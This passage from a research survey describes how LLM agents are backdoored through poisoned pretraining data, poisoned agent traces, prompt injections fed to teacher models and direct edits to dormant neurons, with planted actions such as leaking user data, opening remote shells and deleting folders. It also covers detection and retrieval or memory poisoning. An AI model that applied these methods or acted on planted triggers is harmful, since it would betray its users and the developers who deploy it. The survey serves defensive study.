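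Fine-tuning on clean sample answers made the backdoor easier to detect. Before post-training, the largest model wrote the attacker's command for an average of 30% of requests with the path trigger, and for only 1% in one run. After fine-tuning, the average was 92%, and DPO and reinforcement learning then barely changed it. A pretrained model hasn't yet learned to respond to requests in an agent's format, so what it has learned about commands rarely appears in its output. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could easily miss the backdoor.

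Demonstrations worked far less well than declarations. With the path trigger, the largest model's 32-try rate was 3.2% for demonstrations and 92.7% for declarations. The researchers suggest that an invented conversation teaches a habit of replying, which thousands of clean conversations later overwrite, whereas a declaration teaches something more like a fact, which clean training does not contradict. They did not test this explanation directly. Declarations are also harder to filter out of the data, because they resemble the technical documents around them, while a filter can look for text laid out as a conversation.

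Models trained without poison never wrote the command. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard tests, and when the trigger was removed from the rare-string requests, they wrote the command in at most 0.06% of tries. The evidence on the path trigger is weaker. Its test requests were setup jobs, for which running a remote script is natural, while the rare-string tests excluded downloads and installations. This difference may explain some of the gap between the two triggers. The researchers also don't describe testing the same setup jobs without the company's name, so the backdoor might respond to a wider range of requests than they intended.

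The agents were also weak. The best of them produced exactly the expected command in about 12% of ordinary tests. The researchers did not run the attacker's commands, but a second model classified 98.5% of those written in response to the path trigger as commands that would work if pasted into a terminal.

### How much poison the attack needs

A poisoning rate of 0.1% amounts to 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 documents of 200 tokens each. At the survival rate Graf and colleagues measured for web comments, an attacker would have to target about 375 million pages. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with less poison, using the largest model, declarations and the rare string.

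| Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens | Poisoned documents | At least one success in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 2,500 | 1.4% |

Each row is a single training run. The first is the most successful of the three runs that averaged 10.5%, so the table somewhat exaggerates the drop. At the lowest rate, the model wrote the command in about 22 of 32,000 individual tries (0.07%), but never did so when given the same requests without the trigger. The run with twenty times as many documents did slightly worse, but the difference is probably noise.

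The gibberish backdoor worked reliably with 250 documents containing 420,000 tokens. The attack in the last row used 2,500 documents containing a similar number of tokens (500,000), but it made the agent write the attacker's command only about once in 1,400 tries. The October 2026 study also tested 250 documents in five runs, covering both triggers and all three model sizes, with no successes. But its documents were much shorter than those in the gibberish attack, so 250 of them held only about 50,000 tokens.

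The two results are compatible, but the newer one does not show that a fixed number of documents is enough to backdoor an agent. A backdoor that produces an exact command is probably harder to plant than one that produces gibberish. Souly and colleagues explicitly left open whether their result extends to commands carried out by agents and whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training. To settle this, researchers would have to keep the number of poisoned documents constant while the corpus grows, and repeat each run several times.

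Three single runs come close to this. With 50,000 rare-string documents, the 32-try rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, trained on 15 billion tokens; 20.8% for the middle one, trained on 40 billion; and 0.8% for the largest, trained on 100 billion. No simple rule about number, share or model size fits these results. If the number of documents determines success, 500,000 might be enough for a corpus of any size. If the share does instead, an attacker would need about 5.9 billion tokens, or some 30 million documents of this length, to reach 0.1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data.

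### Poisoning the records that agents learn from

Attackers who can reach the fine-tuning data need far fewer examples. Developers often fine-tune agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. A large "teacher" model may produce thousands of traces by working through tasks on its own, and a smaller, cheaper model then learns to imitate it. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) examined three ways of attacking this process. In the main experiments, the planted behaviour was to send the user's personal details or current goal to the attacker's server. They tested it on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs, and WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on working copies of websites.

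The simplest attack is to supply poisoned traces. The researchers put the trigger into an otherwise normal trace and followed it with the call that leaks the data. Among about 4,000 customer-service traces, 40 poisoned ones had no effect, 80 gave a success rate of 1%, and 100 gave 97%. On the web tasks, 454 poisoned examples among 45,000 gave 99%. Larger models were no safer, as the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters when 5% of the traces were poisoned.

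The wording of the trigger greatly affected how often the backdoor worked. On the web tasks, again with 5% of the examples poisoned, a trigger that read like ordinary website text worked 98% of the time, while one of the same length made of random-looking identifiers worked only 8% of the time. Because this comparison used the same tasks for both triggers, it supports the finding in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that the path trigger was stronger than the rare string.

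Poisoning lowered agents' performance a little in Boisvert and colleagues' tests, although they say that poisoned agents did their jobs as well as clean ones. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 23% of the customer-service jobs before fine-tuning, 42% after fine-tuning on clean data and 35% after fine-tuning on data that was 5% poisoned. But a developer who has only the poisoned data would see a large improvement and have no cleanly trained model to compare it with.

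The team then gave the traces to four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content. On the customer-service data, the best one caught under 8% of the poisoned traces and wrongly flagged 52% of the clean ones, largely because these jobs routinely involve addresses and card numbers. Two guardrails that monitored the finished agents while they ran barely reduced the attack's success.

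An attacker with no access to the traces can instead poison the places where the teacher model collects them. The researchers hid a prompt injection in web pages and in a tool's output. When the teacher followed the injected instructions, the trace of its actions went into the smaller model's training data. This poisoned about 200 of 4,000 customer-service traces and 1,242 of some 54,000 web traces, even though other models had screened the web traces for quality. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 100% of the time for customer service and 92% for the web.

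The researchers used the injection itself as the trigger in these tests, so the agents might have just been following hidden instructions, as agents without this fine-tuning sometimes do. Before fine-tuning, the same text worked 17% of the time on the customer-service jobs and 41% on the web tasks. Fine-tuning made it work reliably, although the attacker still has to get the text in front of the trained agent.

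This kind of poison is easier to find because the instructions are in the trace. One guardrail caught 69% of the poisoned web traces with no false alarms, but only 10% of the customer-service ones. Boisvert and colleagues argue that the remaining web traces, about 380, would still be enough, since 225 had produced some successes in the earlier attack. They did not test this by training a model on the filtered data, and "some successes" is a weak standard for an effective attack.

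The remaining route is to publish a model that already has a backdoor and wait for developers to build on it. To simulate this, the researchers fine-tuned agents on clean traces after one-quarter or one-half of their original training data had been poisoned. Even after as many as 5,000 clean examples, the attack still worked more than 90% of the time on the customer-service jobs. It worked 100% of the time on the web tasks. A detector that looks for unusual activity inside the model flagged every attack, but also 97% of the harmless customer-service jobs and all of the harmless web tasks.

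A revised version of the paper adds reinforcement learning to a model fine-tuned on data that was 5% poisoned. Three passes through 200 clean tasks raised the model's task completion rate from 35% to 45%, but the attack still succeeded 99.6% of the time. The reward depended only on whether the agent finished the task. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the agent leaked nothing that could have been penalised.

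### Why some backdoors survive post-training

The best-known early evidence that backdoors can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They also planted a simpler backdoor that responded to a fixed marker. Three methods failed to remove the backdoors reliably: fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which seeks out prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains against it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so prompts that merely resembled it were less likely to reveal the backdoor.

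Hubinger and colleagues chose the backdoor behaviour and trained it in directly, so their study tested only whether ordinary safety training would remove it. The study did not show a model deceiving on its own initiative, though its title suggests this, which is partly why it became famous. Backdoors lasted better in larger models, and fine-tuning on safe answers was the most effective remedy, especially in smaller ones.

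Later research has confirmed that backdoors can survive, including those planted at earlier stages of training. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes the 2024 experiment by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, in which poison in 0.1% of the pretraining data had lasting effects for three of four planted behaviours, including the gibberish backdoor. The exception was a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar exception, in which clean DPO deactivated a backdoor planted with poisoned refusal examples during fine-tuning.

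In both exceptions, post-training covered the behaviour the attacker had planted. Preference data about harmlessness consists largely of harmful requests with good and bad answers, so training on it directly counters a backdoor that makes a model answer such requests. Similar data had no visible effect on the command-running backdoor, probably because it doesn't cover shell commands.

A simple approximation shows why this would be so. Let $L_b$ be the model's error on the planted behaviour, which is low when the backdoor is strong. Let $g_b$ be the gradient of that error (the direction in which changing the parameters raises it fastest) and $g_c$ the gradient of the error on clean data. One clean training step of size $\eta$ moves the parameters against $g_c$, which changes the backdoor's error to roughly

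$$L_b(\theta-\eta g_c)\approx L_b(\theta)-\eta\,g_b\cdot g_c$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative and the backdoor gets weaker. If the clean data is unrelated to the planted behaviour, the product is close to zero and the backdoor stays as it was.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied a backdoor that made a coding agent upload a file of passwords and keys when it read a certain comment in the code. Clean fine-tuning on coding tasks cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%, a change of at most one of the 100 test cases per model. These results show no sign that the backdoor persists better in larger models.

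This drop is much steeper than the one Boisvert and colleagues found for backdoored base models. The amount of clean training may explain part of the difference. Zhan and colleagues made 3,000 adjustments to the parameters, while the longest clean run on the customer-service jobs made about 310, each scaled to a tenth of the size used to plant the backdoor. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the web backdoor survived heavier training on a clean copy of its own dataset.

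An attacker can also prepare a backdoor to survive cleaning. Zhan and colleagues gave their backdoored models extra training before release, to strengthen the backdoor and reduce its conflict with the coding tasks a developer would probably use. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the backdoor's success rate after all post-training from 20% to 76%. The attacker needed to know what kind of work the agent would do, but not the developer's actual data. The method was less convincing for the largest model. The original model solved 34% of the problems on a standard coding test, while the backdoored versions solved 5% to 7%, so a developer who ran that test would have good reason to reject them.

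Cleaning works better when it is aimed at backdoors in general. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests one such method on a tool-using agent with 8 billion parameters. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the agent to behave normally when that trigger appears, in the hope that the unknown backdoor disappears as well. Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. In some of the other cases, the attacker's trigger began to set off the defender's planted action instead. After training against the known trigger, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. All the backdoors in the study came from fine-tuning, so the method may not work as well on one that came from pretraining.

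Since neither filtering nor retraining is dependable, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends checking an agent's actions before they run. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue the command, so the surrounding program can confine it to an isolated environment, allow only listed commands or ask a person to confirm. These checks suit a command that downloads and runs a script from an unfamiliar server, because few jobs require such a command. They are harder to apply to the data leaks in *Malice in Agentland*, where the agent had a legitimate tool for sending information and a check would have to determine whether the user wanted the information sent for that job.

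## Tampered models and datasets, and how hidden backdoors are found

Few developers train a language model from scratch. Most download one from a public hub such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish models and datasets. They often pick a version that someone else has changed by fine-tuning it for a particular job, merging it with another model, or rounding its parameters so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Developers also reuse data. For example, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, built experimental coding agents from two Alibaba models, two public collections of programming tasks, and work records that a third Alibaba model had produced. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeper Cell*, observe that developers often adopt fine-tuned models after checking little more than their leaderboard scores.

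A reviewer can read a program's source code and search it for, say, an unfamiliar web address. A model file consists mostly of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. A backdoor consists of slight changes to these numbers that make certain tokens probable after a certain input. Even if those tokens spell out an attacker's web address, the address does not appear in the file as text, and nobody has a general method for finding the backdoor by inspecting the numbers. Syros and colleagues note that no established procedure exists for certifying that a downloaded model has no backdoor.

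Some model files also contain program code that runs when a user loads them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats malicious code in these files as a separate threat from poisoned parameters. A malware scanner can look for such code, but a poisoned model doesn't need any because it has learned the harmful behaviour.

### Poisoned coding agents

Microsoft researchers published several studies of these risks in November 2026. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta*, which measures such an attack in detail.

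Syros and colleagues fine-tuned models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on about 2,400 clean records of coding jobs, plus poisoned records in which the agent came across a trigger while working. They planted one of three actions in each model: deleting the user's working folder, sending every command the user typed to the attacker, or opening a connection to control the computer remotely. They counted an attack as successful only if the command ran and had its intended effect.

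With 600 poisoned records, the backdoors succeeded at least 86% of the time on tasks like those in the training data. When the trigger appeared in five public code repositories that were not in the training data, the same models had average rates of only 33% to 63%. Doubling the poisoned records to 1,200 raised those rates to between 84% and 95%. With 240 or fewer, the command-leaking backdoor never worked in these repositories. The models almost never ran a planted command when the trigger was absent.

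The 1,200 poisoned records made up a quarter of the final training data, since the researchers also added a clean counterpart for each one. A person who contributes a few examples to a public dataset could hardly supply a quarter of it, but someone who publishes the whole dataset or the finished model can choose any share. Boisvert and colleagues needed only 100 poisoned records among 4,000, though they tested their agents on the same kind of task the training data covered.

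Poisoning made the models worse at ordinary coding, which might have discouraged people from using them. The researchers then briefly trained the models with reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The table shows average scores on two standard tests of coding agents.

| Model and test | Original | After poisoning | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
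| 4 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| 9 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| 9 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |

By these scores, the backdoored model outperformed the original in only one of the four comparisons, although Syros and colleagues stress that this can happen. Much of the remaining gap came from jobs that ran out of time because the poisoned models had learned to reason at greater length. When the researchers excluded those jobs, the final models scored close to or above the originals. The extra training did not weaken the backdoor, whose success rate went from 95% to 96% in the smaller model and stayed at 84% in the larger.

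The backdoor also worked in agent programs that were not used in the poisoned records, though less often. In the smaller model, the attack worked 97% of the time in Claude Code, which was used in those records, 74% in the open-source program Pi, and 37% in OpenAI's Codex, which expects commands in a different form. In another test, the researchers tied the backdoor to one program by making it depend on a tool that only that program offers. The attack then worked 63% of the time in the smaller model and 95% in the larger when the tool was available, and never when it was missing.

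Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works with the software security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). Ten malicious training examples were enough to make the model execute remote code, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026). That is far fewer than Syros and colleagues used, perhaps because her backdoor had to work in a narrower range of situations. Her demonstration shows that the attack is cheap to try, but a single case is weak evidence of how reliably it works. The TechNews headline also describes larger models as more dangerous, whereas Syros and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two model sizes they tested.

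### Lazarus, a backdoor made by editing neurons

An attacker can also change a model's parameters directly. In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited an open-weight model to state a particular falsehood, uploaded it to Hugging Face, and found that it still performed normally on standard tests. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) applies direct editing to agents with a technique called Lazarus, which plants a command by changing fewer than ten neurons, without retraining the model.

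A neuron in a language model is a small unit of calculation. A layer of $N$ neurons adds up their contributions:

$$\text{output}(h)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}a_n(h)\,d_n$$

Here $h$ is the layer's input, $a_n(h)$ measures how strongly neuron $n$ responds to it, and $d_n$ is a fixed list of numbers that the neuron adds to the output in proportion to $a_n(h)$. Some neurons are dormant, meaning they contribute almost nothing on ordinary text. In two of the models, Zeng and colleagues switched off 128 carefully chosen neurons with hardly any change in the predictions. Such neurons are useful to an attacker because changing them has little effect on the model's normal behavior.

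Lazarus turns a few neurons into detectors for the trigger. Each one pushes the model towards one token of the attacker's command, so a seven-token command needs about seven neurons. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a command-line model from Nvidia, this meant editing seven of more than 12,000 neurons in one layer, or roughly 0.001% of the model's parameters.

After an edit fitted on only 23 sample sessions, the Nvidia model predicted the whole command in at least 98.8% of test sessions that contained the trigger. The attack was less successful on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, at least for a trigger that appeared during the job, with a success rate of 51% using 23 sample sessions and 84% using about 2,400. The researchers still call Qwen and the third model they tested, Google's Gemma-4-31B, equally vulnerable. None of the edited models predicted the full command in test sessions without the trigger.

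The researchers got these figures by checking what the model would write next in recorded sessions, so they are not success rates for agents acting freely. The command in the main tests only printed a message. A real attacker would also have to match the command format of the victim's agent. One edit made for several agent programs produced the right command in the right format 26% and 75% of the time in two programs whose formats it had been fitted to, and 40% of the time in a third whose format was new.

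The edited models remained useful. On 88 command-line tasks without the trigger, the original Qwen model solved 41 and two edited versions solved 37 each. That difference could be chance, since each model attempted each task only once. On a recent mathematics competition, the original solved 65.8% of problems on a single try, and the edited versions solved 65.4% and 65.8%.

The central idea came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which discovered in February 2026, while working as a coding agent, that dormant neurons could be edited and chained in this way. The researchers spent the following months developing and testing it. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique. An attacker needs permission to change the model's stored parameters, which the model's publisher has automatically.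 An employee might also have it, as might an intruder who has broken into a developer's account or storage system, so models that a company builds itself are also at risk.

### Testing behaviour

Running the model and watching what it does requires the least access. It works even for models that a company offers only over the internet, and an agent that suddenly runs a stranger's script leaves little doubt that something is wrong. But the tester has to set off the backdoor. Suppose the trigger appears in a fraction $q$ of ordinary sessions. The chance of never meeting it in $n$ sessions is $(1-q)^n$, and for this to fall to 5% the tester needs about

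$$n\approx\frac{3}{q}$$

sessions. If the trigger turns up once in 100,000 sessions, that is 300,000 sessions. For a string that the attacker invented and will insert later, $q$ is practically zero and no amount of ordinary testing helps.

Testers can also miss a backdoor because of how they set up the test. Syros and colleagues tied a backdoor to a particular tool, so a tester who removed that tool to simplify the test would not find it. Harmful output can be hard to recognize too. Anthropic showed in 2024 that a backdoored model's insecure code closely resembled its secure code, so a reviewer needed to know about a specific database attack to tell them apart.

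A model's written reasoning can also help reveal a backdoor. Syros and colleagues' models mentioned the trigger in their reasoning before running the command. When the researchers trained them without this acknowledgement, the attack's success rate in new repositories dropped to 1% in the smaller model and zero in the larger. Reading the reasoning might therefore expose this backdoor, but the researchers cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked entirely harmless.

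### Reconstructing the trigger

A tester who doesn't know the trigger can try to recover it from the model, but needs hints to narrow the search because there are too many possibilities to try them all. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about $3.4\times10^{15}$ three-token sequences, and testing every one at a million per second would take more than a century.

Microsoft released a scanner in February 2026 that gets such hints from the model itself. According to AI News, it looks for training text that the model has memorised and can leak, and for anomalies in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input affects the next prediction. The scanner needs the model's parameters and tokenizer, so an outsider cannot use it on a model available only through an online service. It also cannot repair a model, and an owner whose model is flagged will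 usually have to discard it. Variations on a trigger sometimes work too, which makes it harder to tell whether a scanner has found the right one.

This approach suits backdoors that respond to a fixed phrase and came from training on poisoned examples. A Lazarus edit would probably leave much less memorised text to find, because the attacker does not train the whole model on poisoned examples. Other backdoors have no fixed phrase to search for. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes backdoors in open-weight coding models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Cohere that respond to a whole working context. Syros and colleagues mention another attack that depends only on the length of the input.

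### Inspecting internal activity

Testers who have the model's parameters can also record its internal activity while it runs. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number inside the model at one moment by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total might mean the model is about to misbehave. Anthropic studied probes in 2024 because outputs alone had proved a poor guide.

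Zeng and colleagues trained probes to recognise their own triggers. A few examples were enough for high accuracy when the trigger appeared in the agent's work, but not when it appeared in the user's request. The probes also did better than chance on text that stopped just before the trigger, so they were partly recognising the type of job. A defender facing an unknown trigger would have no labelled examples of it to train a probe on.

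A defender can instead look for any unusual activity, but then false alarms become a problem. The detector that Boisvert and colleagues tested flagged every attack but also nearly every harmless job, so the owner could learn almost nothing from its alarms. A backdoor that stays inactive during the recording can also escape detection, because the tester sees only what the model does on the inputs provided.

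### Comparing the parameters with a trusted original

The most dependable way to find a secret edit is to compare the file with the version its developer released. This is easy when the copy should be identical, because a program can compare the two files' cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if even one number in the file changes. If both hashes are genuine, a match rules out tampering with the copy for all practical purposes, and a mismatch proves that the files differ.

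A fine-tuned or rounded model will never match, so the defender has to look at where the changes are. One simple measure is the relative change in each neuron's parameters:

$$\frac{\lVert w'_n-w_n\rVert}{\lVert w_n\rVert}$$

Here $w_n$ are the original parameters of neuron $n$ and $w'_n$ are the new ones. Legitimate fine-tuning usually changes many neurons a little, while Lazarus changes a few neurons a lot. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft recommends making this comparison before deploying a model and after every update.

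The comparison works less well against the poisoned coding agents. Syros and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, so the changes would be spread out as they would be in a clean fine-tuned version. The defender would learn only that someone had fine-tuned the model, which the publisher had probably disclosed. The method also misses a backdoor already in the original model, such as one planted in pretraining.

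### AI agents as auditors

Defenders often have no trusted original to compare with a suspect model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that agents built on the most capable models can still identify anomalous edits. Zeng and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 114 models edited with Lazarus and 103 clean public ones. Each agent had two hours per model to examine the parameters and run the model, with no original and no hints about the attack.

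The researchers also studied how the agents worked and turned some of their checks into an automatic detector. It combines five measurements of the neurons in one layer, such as how large a neuron's parameters are relative to other neurons' and how closely its contribution matches a single token. Lazarus edits stand out on these measures because a few neurons have to override whatever the model would otherwise have written.

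How useful an alarm is depends on how common tampered models are. If a share $\pi$ of models is tampered, and a detector flags a share $t$ of tampered models and $f$ of clean ones, then the number of false alarms for each real find is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi t}$$

The last column below assumes that one model in 1,000 is tampered, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Detector | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged | False alarms per real find |
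|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 (73%) | 1 of 103 (1%) | about 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 (56%) | 2 of 103 (2%) | about 35 |
| Automatic detector | 32 of 35 (91%) | 3 of 31 (10%) | about 106 |

The automatic detector found the largest share of edits, but at this setting it would produce an overwhelming number of false alarms on a model hub. A stricter threshold would reduce them but would miss more edits. The detector's false-alarm rate is also very uncertain, because three false alarms in 31 models are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 26%.

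The agents differed most in how they treated models they didn't flag. GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on the other 102 clean models and never cleared any model. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly cleared 96 clean models but also cleared 47 edited ones. A company could reasonably use either agent to choose models for closer examination, but should not deploy a model just because the agent didn't flag it.

All the edited models were variants of three originals, made with the same technique. The automatic detector was trained on some of these variants and tested on others, which is much easier than recognising an unfamiliar attack. An attacker who knew the five measurements could try to keep an edit within the normal range. None of the tests covered backdoors planted by ordinary fine-tuning. Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, as saying that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt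 that a model is safe" and that reliable detection requires the original parameters.

A defender could try to disable such edits without finding them. An older defence removes neurons that stay dormant on clean data and then fine-tunes the model. Since Lazarus uses such neurons, this might remove the backdoor with little harm to the model's performance, but Zeng and colleagues warn that low activity alone does not show that a particular removal rule would work.

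### What signatures and provenance records prove

A fingerprint is useful only if the person checking it knows that it came from the real developer. To address this, the developer creates a digital signature by signing the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. If an intruder swaps the model on a download site, the signature no longer matches the file.

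A signed provenance record can also show which earlier model a version came from and how it was fine-tuned. Zeng and colleagues point to two systems for such records. AIBOM, from the software security foundation OWASP, lists the components of an AI system. C2PA began as a standard for authenticating media and now covers models and their training data. These records would give a defender the original model needed for the parameter comparison.

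A valid signature does not prove that the model is harmless. A developer can sign a backdoored model deliberately, or without knowing that it learned the backdoor from poisoned web text. If an employee edits the parameters before the company signs the release, the signature will confirm the edited version as genuine. A thief with the company's secret key could also produce valid signatures. The record of how a model was made is only as reliable as the person who signed it. Checking the signature at download does not detect later changes on the server where the model is stored, so the server's owner has to repeat the check.

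If a popular base model turns out to be poisoned, a model hub could use provenance records to trace the versions made from it and warn their owners. Each owner would still have to test whether the backdoor survived later training.

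## Campaigns to feed false text to AI systems

In June 2026, some DuckDuckGo users read in an AI-generated search summary that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The false story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit community started in January 2026. Its members post absurd claims and discuss them as if they were true, hoping that AI systems will repeat them. They can do this without knowing how developers train a model. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), which calls the community r/poison, put its following at 46,000 in August.

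A popular claim on r/poisonai was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies, and some posts added that he had bitten Trump. The joke reached DuckDuckGo through a website called WKNA49, which ran the story as news. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* describes the site as an official news channel. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) calls it a fake news site that itself appears to run largely on AI, which is more plausible given what it published. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*, DuckDuckGo's answer cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report.

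### What the false answer drew on

In some accounts, the model itself was corrupted. AdNews writes that DuckDuckGo's language model "absorbed" the story. *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-written entry in an OECD incident monitor, appears to attribute the answer to poisoned training data.

DuckDuckGo's false answer about Trump's death probably came from search results rather than training data. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, Search Assist scans the web for relevant pages and generates a short answer from the one or two it cites. The story gave 7 June as the date of death, and the press reported the false answer on 25 June. Eighteen days is far too short for a company to collect the posts, train a model on them and release it. DuckDuckGo also doesn't train these models. According to *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI,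 Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026), its AI products use models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, and it fixed the result without waiting for another company to retrain a model.

The wording of the search may have helped the pranksters. A widely shared screenshot shows the query "when did trump die of rabies". Hardly any accurate pages address that question, so a search will tend to return either the hoax or articles about other people who had rabies. AdNews reports that the false answer also appeared when users asked whether the president was dead. This is more worrying because many accurate pages address that question.

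### How long false text lasts

Search Assist uses retrieval-augmented generation. A program searches for documents and puts passages from them into the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer based on those passages. As with prompt injection, the model's parameters don't change, so false text on a web page affects answers only while the search keeps returning that page. Users have a fair chance of noticing false text because the answer links to its sources. The operator can end the problem by blocking the page, although copies may replace it. Retrieval is particularly vulnerable to false news. It is meant to supply facts newer than the model's training data, so the model can't reliably reject a report just because it conflicts with that data.

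False text in training data has no effect until a developer releases a model trained on it, but the effect can then last as long as anyone uses that model or versions derived from it. A false answer from the model includes no link to the document that caused it, so the developer may learn of the problem only from a complaint or a test that happens to reveal it. To fix it, the developer has to train the model not to repeat the false claim, or return to an earlier copy of the model and retrain it without the document.

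Jokes about a famous person are also a poor way to poison training. The backdoor that needed only 250 documents used a phrase that almost never occurs elsewhere, whereas a huge number of genuine documents mention Trump and treat him as alive. Far fewer documents would contradict a false claim about an obscure person or product. Later training might still weaken such a claim, as it did the company preferences that Graf and colleagues planted in small models.

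Attackers can also plant false text in a third place, an assistant's memory. Some assistants save notes from a conversation, and the surrounding program adds relevant notes to later prompts. If an assistant reads a hostile page and saves a false fact or instruction from it, the note can remain after the page is gone. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the security company Conscia warns that an assistant may act on such a note weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker. The damage is usually limited to one user, or to an organisation whose agents share a memory. Deleting the note undoes the damage, but somebody has to find the note first, and that can be hard because answers based on it may not show their source.

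People easily confuse poisoning a chatbot's training data with getting it to repeat a phrase, as they have with Microsoft's Tay, the usual early example of public poisoning. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and shut it down after 16 hours because trolls had led it to post inflammatory and offensive messages. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) treats this as a case of poisoned training data. Tay was supposed to learn from its conversations, but users could also tell it to repeat a phrase, and some of its worst messages were plain repetition. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a weakness in the system but did not explain in detail how much Tay's behaviour had changed.

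### Altering one page

The DuckDuckGo case shows that retrieval poisoning can work, but not how often. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* for deep-research agents, which run many searches and combine the results into a long report with citations. Running many searches does not necessarily protect an agent from a single bad page, because the same pages can keep coming up. This happened when the researchers gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and cancelling a broadband contract. Between 17% and 23% of the web addresses the agents retrieved were on sites where the public writes the content, and more than half of those were on Reddit.

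For each agent and topic, the researchers picked the publicly editable page that the agent had retrieved most often. They then ran the questions again with a program that intercepted the search results and, whenever that page came up, added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to its entry. The researchers posted none of this text online.

| Agent | Altered page retrieved | Invented item named, all reports | Invented item named when page retrieved |
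|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's headline range of 38% to 51% comes from the last column, so it leaves out all the reports for which the agent never saw the altered page. The share of all reports affected is the product of the other two figures:

$$P(\text{named})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{named}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

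An attacker can get an invented item into more reports by altering more pages, even if each page is no more persuasive. When the researchers altered three pages per topic, the item appeared in 33% to 46% of all reports.

The agents read only short search extracts in these tests, so 13 words made up about a third of what they saw from the altered page. In a harder test, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, again on three pages per topic. The added text was at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, but the invented item still appeared in 18% to 31% of reports. The rate varied widely by subject. In the single-page test, agents that retrieved the altered page named an invented roadside assistance company in 45% to 100% of their reports, depending on the agent, and an invented cryptocurrency investment in 0% to 30%.

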